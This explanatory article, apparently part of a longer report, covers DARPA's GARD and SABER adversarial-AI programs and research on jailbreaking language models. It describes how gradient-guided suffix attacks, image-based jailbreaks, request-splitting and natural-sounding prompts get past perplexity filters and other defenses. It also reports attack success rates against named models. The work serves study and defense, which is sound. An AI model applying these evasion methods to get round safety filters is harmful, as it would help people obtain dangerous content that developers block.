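DARPA had planned to start SABER in early November 2025, but the known contracts are from 2026. BAE Systems received $3,888,370 on February 1, according to DARPA's award notice for SABER (2026). HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists 51 bids for the work and an end date of January 31, 2028. Lockheed Martin also received $4,699,075 on February 1, according to BidPulsar, another such site.

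In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks. The company also built testing tools for JATIC, so it has experience with both natural disturbances and deliberate attacks. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, somewhat more than the Pentagon requested for GARD in fiscal 2024 alone.

If SABER's schedule runs from the February contracts, the ground-vehicle exercise should have begun around June 2026, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. The drone exercise would begin around March 2027. No results appear to be public yet.

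The Pentagon could learn a great deal about attacks on AI from SABER, but few of the results may ever become public. People who attend the exercises need Secret clearances, and contractors need DARPA's permission to publish anything about the program. GARD, by contrast, gave away its code, data and training materials, so outsiders could check the work and build on it.

### Is SABER GARD's successor?

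DARPA does not call SABER a successor to GARD. SABER's notices, solicitation, slides, Q&A list and web page do not mention GARD, although the same DARPA office ran both programs and announced SABER within about a year of GARD's end.

GARD and SABER both deal with systems that interpret sensor data, and both cover patches and poisoning. DARPA also kept language models out of SABER's exercises. But GARD paid researchers to build defenses, whereas DARPA said that SABER "is not interested in defense." SABER's red team will give feedback to the people who own the vehicles and drones, but making those machines more robust is outside the program, so someone else will have to fix any serious weakness it finds.

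The clearest trace of GARD's tools is just an image on one of Bastian's slides, credited to ART's documentation. Bastian evidently knew of the library, but he argues on the same slide that no adequate tools existed for red-teaming AI under operational conditions. ART also started outside GARD.

NIST's work also plays only a minor part in SABER. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) borrows NIST's definition of a red team, a general cybersecurity term, but doesn't use the attack taxonomy. SABER's documents share many words with the taxonomy, such as poisoning, evasion and white-box, but these were standard in the field before either GARD or NIST's first draft. DARPA also uses the term "hidden-box," which is not a NIST category, so it was not simply copying the taxonomy.

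## Does GARD's work on images help with large language models?

GARD's work helps researchers test language models more than defend them. The program dealt with images, sound and video, and few defenses from that research work reliably on text. Its central lesson, that every defense needs to be tested with an attack designed against it, also applies to text. At least four papers on language models credit GARD with part of their funding.

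Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

### What changes from pixels to words

An attacker can change a pixel value by a tiny amount, using the gradient to find which direction raises the loss. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so the smallest change an attacker can make to a token is to swap it for another. The gradient can suggest which swaps to try, but the attacker still has to test them. With a list of 32,000 tokens, a common size in 2023, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

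Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found a workable method that combines hints from the gradient with random search to produce a string of gibberish that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, reported that the method used up to 513,000 model evaluations, and estimated that such attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images.

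Changes to a prompt also have no natural size limit. Image researchers limit the change to each pixel because the correct label depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the right answer, so the model hasn't been fooled. But instructions for a bomb are harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so the attacker can write anything that fits in the model's input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this leaves researchers without a common way to compare attacks and defenses. Jain and colleagues proposed limiting how much computing the attacker can use instead. That is sensible, but any such limit will need revising as computing gets cheaper and attacks get more efficient.

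Scoring attacks is also harder, because an image label is right or wrong but "harmful" has no formal definition. Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry," so a harmless or nonsensical answer could count as a jailbreak. Many researchers now ask another language model to judge the response.

These judges can be badly wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with human labels on 6,642 responses to attacks, all of which a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people labeled only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%, though its text mistakenly gives that percentage for the harmless group. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges did little better than guessing. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success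 rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

The judges would look better in ordinary use than on this sample, which leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to recognize. But a reported success rate is based on the number of flagged responses, so false alarms inflate it.

Language models that accept images are vulnerable to the kind of attack GARD studied. An attacker can follow the gradient to adjust a picture's pixels so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. According to Jain and colleagues, optimized attacks on large language models first became practical with these models. GARD's methods are most directly useful here, even though its software offers little for language models. But the usual limit on pixel changes only makes sense if the picture has to look harmless to someone else, such as a photograph on a web page that an AI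 assistant will read. A user who uploads the picture to attack the model has no reason to keep the changes small.

### Image defenses tried on text in 2023

Jain and colleagues tested three families of defense from image research (detection, preprocessing and adversarial training) against the attack from Zou's team. They used small open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table gives their results for Vicuna, except in the last row, which is for Alpaca.

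| Defense | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 79% | 0% | Flags 11% of ordinary prompts |
| Paraphrasing | 79% | 5% | Answer quality falls by about 10% |
| Splitting tokens into smaller pieces | 79% | 52% | Win rate against a reference model falls from 54% to 48% |
| Training on harmful prompts | 96% | 95% | Win rate falls from 49% to 47% |

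The filter measures how predictable a prompt is. For a prompt of n tokens, let pᵢ be the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. Then:

log perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log pₙ)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the score would be about 2.3, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be about 9.2. Optimized gibberish scores high, so the filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score among a collection of plainly worded harmful prompts.

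The filter caught nearly all the attacks on five models. But it also flagged 6% of ordinary prompts on average, or 9% in a stricter version that checks the prompt ten tokens at a time. Few companies would reject that many legitimate requests, so the filter would be more useful for deciding which prompts need a closer look.

The researchers then attacked their own filter by making the search favor predictable text. The attack nearly always got past the basic version, but only 20% of attempts got past the stricter one, and favoring predictability more strongly made the attack fail. This surprised them, because an attacker working on images can usually fool the model and evade the filter at the same time with ease. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that later attacks used natural-sounding text to get past perplexity filters.

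Paraphrasing resembles the image defenses that compress or redraw a picture before it reaches the model. When ChatGPT rewrote each prompt, it usually dropped the gibberish, and the success rate on Vicuna fell to what it was without an attack. But with knowledge of the paraphrasing model's internals, Jain and colleagues could craft an input that made it reproduce an adversarial prompt word for word. Athalye and colleagues had shown the same kind of weakness in image preprocessing five years earlier.

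The adversarial training result provides little evidence about whether the method would work on text with enough compute. Proper adversarial training runs the attack at every step, which was far too slow when a single attack string could take hours to find. Jain and colleagues instead used harmful prompts written by people, so their model never trained on the attack it later faced. Alpaca also complied with about 95% of harmful requests before any attack, so the attack could barely raise that rate. The experiment does show that a modest amount of ordinary safety training did not help much.

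### How far do mathematical guarantees reach?

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, so it avoids the contest between attacks and defenses. The standard example for images is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave it a firm mathematical basis. The method has a model classify many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely shifts those copies, so it can't change many of the answers.

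Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and p₂ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The label can't change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

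Here the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose σ is 0.5, the winning label gets at least 90% of the votes, and the runner-up gets at most 10%. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The defender estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

The guarantee holds only within a small region around each image. If the attacker changes all 270,000 values of a 300 by 300 color photograph equally, a total change of 0.64 allows only about 0.3 of a brightness level per value. The standard attack limit is 8 levels, about 25 times as much.

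Smoothing doesn't transfer directly to prompts, because nobody can add a little random noise to a word. Kumar and colleagues used a different method, called erase-and-check, for attacks that add tokens to a harmful prompt. In the simplest case, the attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end. The defender checks the full prompt with a safety filter, then removes the last token and checks again, and so on until 20 tokens are gone. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the defender rejects the prompt. One of these 21 versions must be the original request, so the defender will reject the prompt if the filter would have caught that request without the added tokens.

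With Llama 2 as the filter, the method was guaranteed to detect 92% of the harmful prompts in the test, and it accepted 97% of the safe ones. A small classifier trained for the task detected all the harmful prompts, although its training data included prompts from the same collection. In safety filtering, an attacker has no reason to make a safe prompt look harmful, so the guarantee only has to cover harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues found that using this fact gave much better guarantees than smoothing.

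However, the number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can put the tokens elsewhere. In a prompt of 100 tokens, there are more than 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 scattered tokens to remove. A larger problem is that the guarantee covers only added tokens, so it doesn't apply when an attacker rewords the request, invents a role for the model to play, or spreads the request over several messages.

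Later work has the same kind of limit. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, extends smoothing to language models, but only for small changes that preserve the meaning, such as swapping in synonyms. This could help protect a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. But a jailbreaker doesn't have to stay close to the wording or meaning of an original text, and in 2025 there was still no known guarantee against such an attacker.

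### Which language model papers did GARD help fund?

Erase-and-check is the clearest case of GARD money supporting a defense for language models. Kumar and colleagues credit the program by name and cite the number of its solicitation. Three other papers also name GARD:

- *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), which is about recognizing machine-written text
- *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024)
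- *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), which examines attacks with goals other than jailbreaking, such as extracting information or making a system unavailable

The first two of these papers and the one by Kumar and colleagues cite the same career award from the National Science Foundation. Such awards go to individual researchers, so the three papers probably came from one group. All four papers also list several other funders and don't specify what each one paid for. GARD supported this work, but the researchers might well have done it without its funding.

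It is also odd that two of the four papers present new attacks, since DARPA had told GARD's defense teams not to invent any. Perhaps the other funders paid for that work, or DARPA relaxed the rule. Either way, the attack research helped defenders. Jain and colleagues had based their hopes partly on the large amount of computation needed to attack text, and five months later one GARD-funded paper described in its title an attack that took a minute on a single processor.

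The two best-known papers from 2023 provide no evidence of a link to GARD. Jain and colleagues list no funders. One of them, Jonas Geiping, also worked on *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, but a shared author doesn't show that GARD paid for both. Zou and colleagues credit DARPA, but under a different agreement, whose number dates it to 2015, four years before GARD.

### Is the field making progress?

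Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks and defenses for language models is making no progress. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, including Nicholas Carlini, who also helped break the image defenses of 2018. The group points out that researchers working on images had a clear goal, a fixed limit on the attacker and a simple score, but still had no reliable solution after a decade. Research on jailbreaks has none of these advantages. People still find stronger attacks by hand than computers find by optimization, so a defender can't automatically generate the strongest attacks and train a model against them. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat a test.

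The argument applies to poisoning, which GARD also studied. To measure the effect of poisoned data, a researcher would normally train one model with it and one without. That is cheap for a small image classifier, but a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars.

One objection Rando and colleagues consider is that the field only looks worse because it has given up an artificial problem for a real one. Nobody outside a laboratory needed protection against pixel changes of exactly 8/255, whereas people do try to misuse chatbots. This is a fair explanation of why progress is hard to see, but it doesn't show that there has been any.

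Another objection is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images correctly, because a chatbot can refuse ever to give instructions for making explosives, while an image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so the developer still has to decide which answers are harmful in combination.

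The strongest evidence against them comes from measured improvements in real systems. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used one classifier to check prompts before they reached a model and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, far less than the perplexity filter's one prompt in ten, but required about 24% more computation. Red teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question. A participant in a public challenge soon found one for a later version.

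Longer reasoning seems to help as well. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports that when reasoning models had more time to reason before answering, the success rate of many attacks, though not all, fell toward zero. The models needed no special training against those attacks, so this approach avoids the main computational burden of adversarial training.

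By mid-2026, models differed enormously in how well they resisted the same attack. In one set of tests in *DARWIN* (2026), an automated attack from 2023 had these success rates:

| Target | Attack success |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.7% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3Guard (a separate safety filter) | 58.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (a separate safety filter) | 44.2% |

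Even if the scoring is imperfect, the gap between 1.5% and 52.7% is probably too large to be noise. Some developers have evidently learned to stop this attack most of the time. But the two separate filters did poorly, so adding a classifier doesn't guarantee much protection. The tests also used a published attack, which is the same weakness that GARD's own rules had. An attacker who studied Claude Sonnet 4.6 specifically might succeed far more than 1.5% of the time.

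Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that the worst case has barely improved and that layers of secret filters make it harder for outsiders to tell whether it has. They are right to separate the average from the worst case, but "no progress" is too strong, because most people who try to misuse a model are not expert attackers, and a defense that stops 95% of attempts prevents a lot of harm. The worst case matters most where one success could be catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon.

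In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause suggests that, nearly two years after the classifier results, Anthropic expects its filters to get better but doesn't consider them good enough yet for a general release of its next models.
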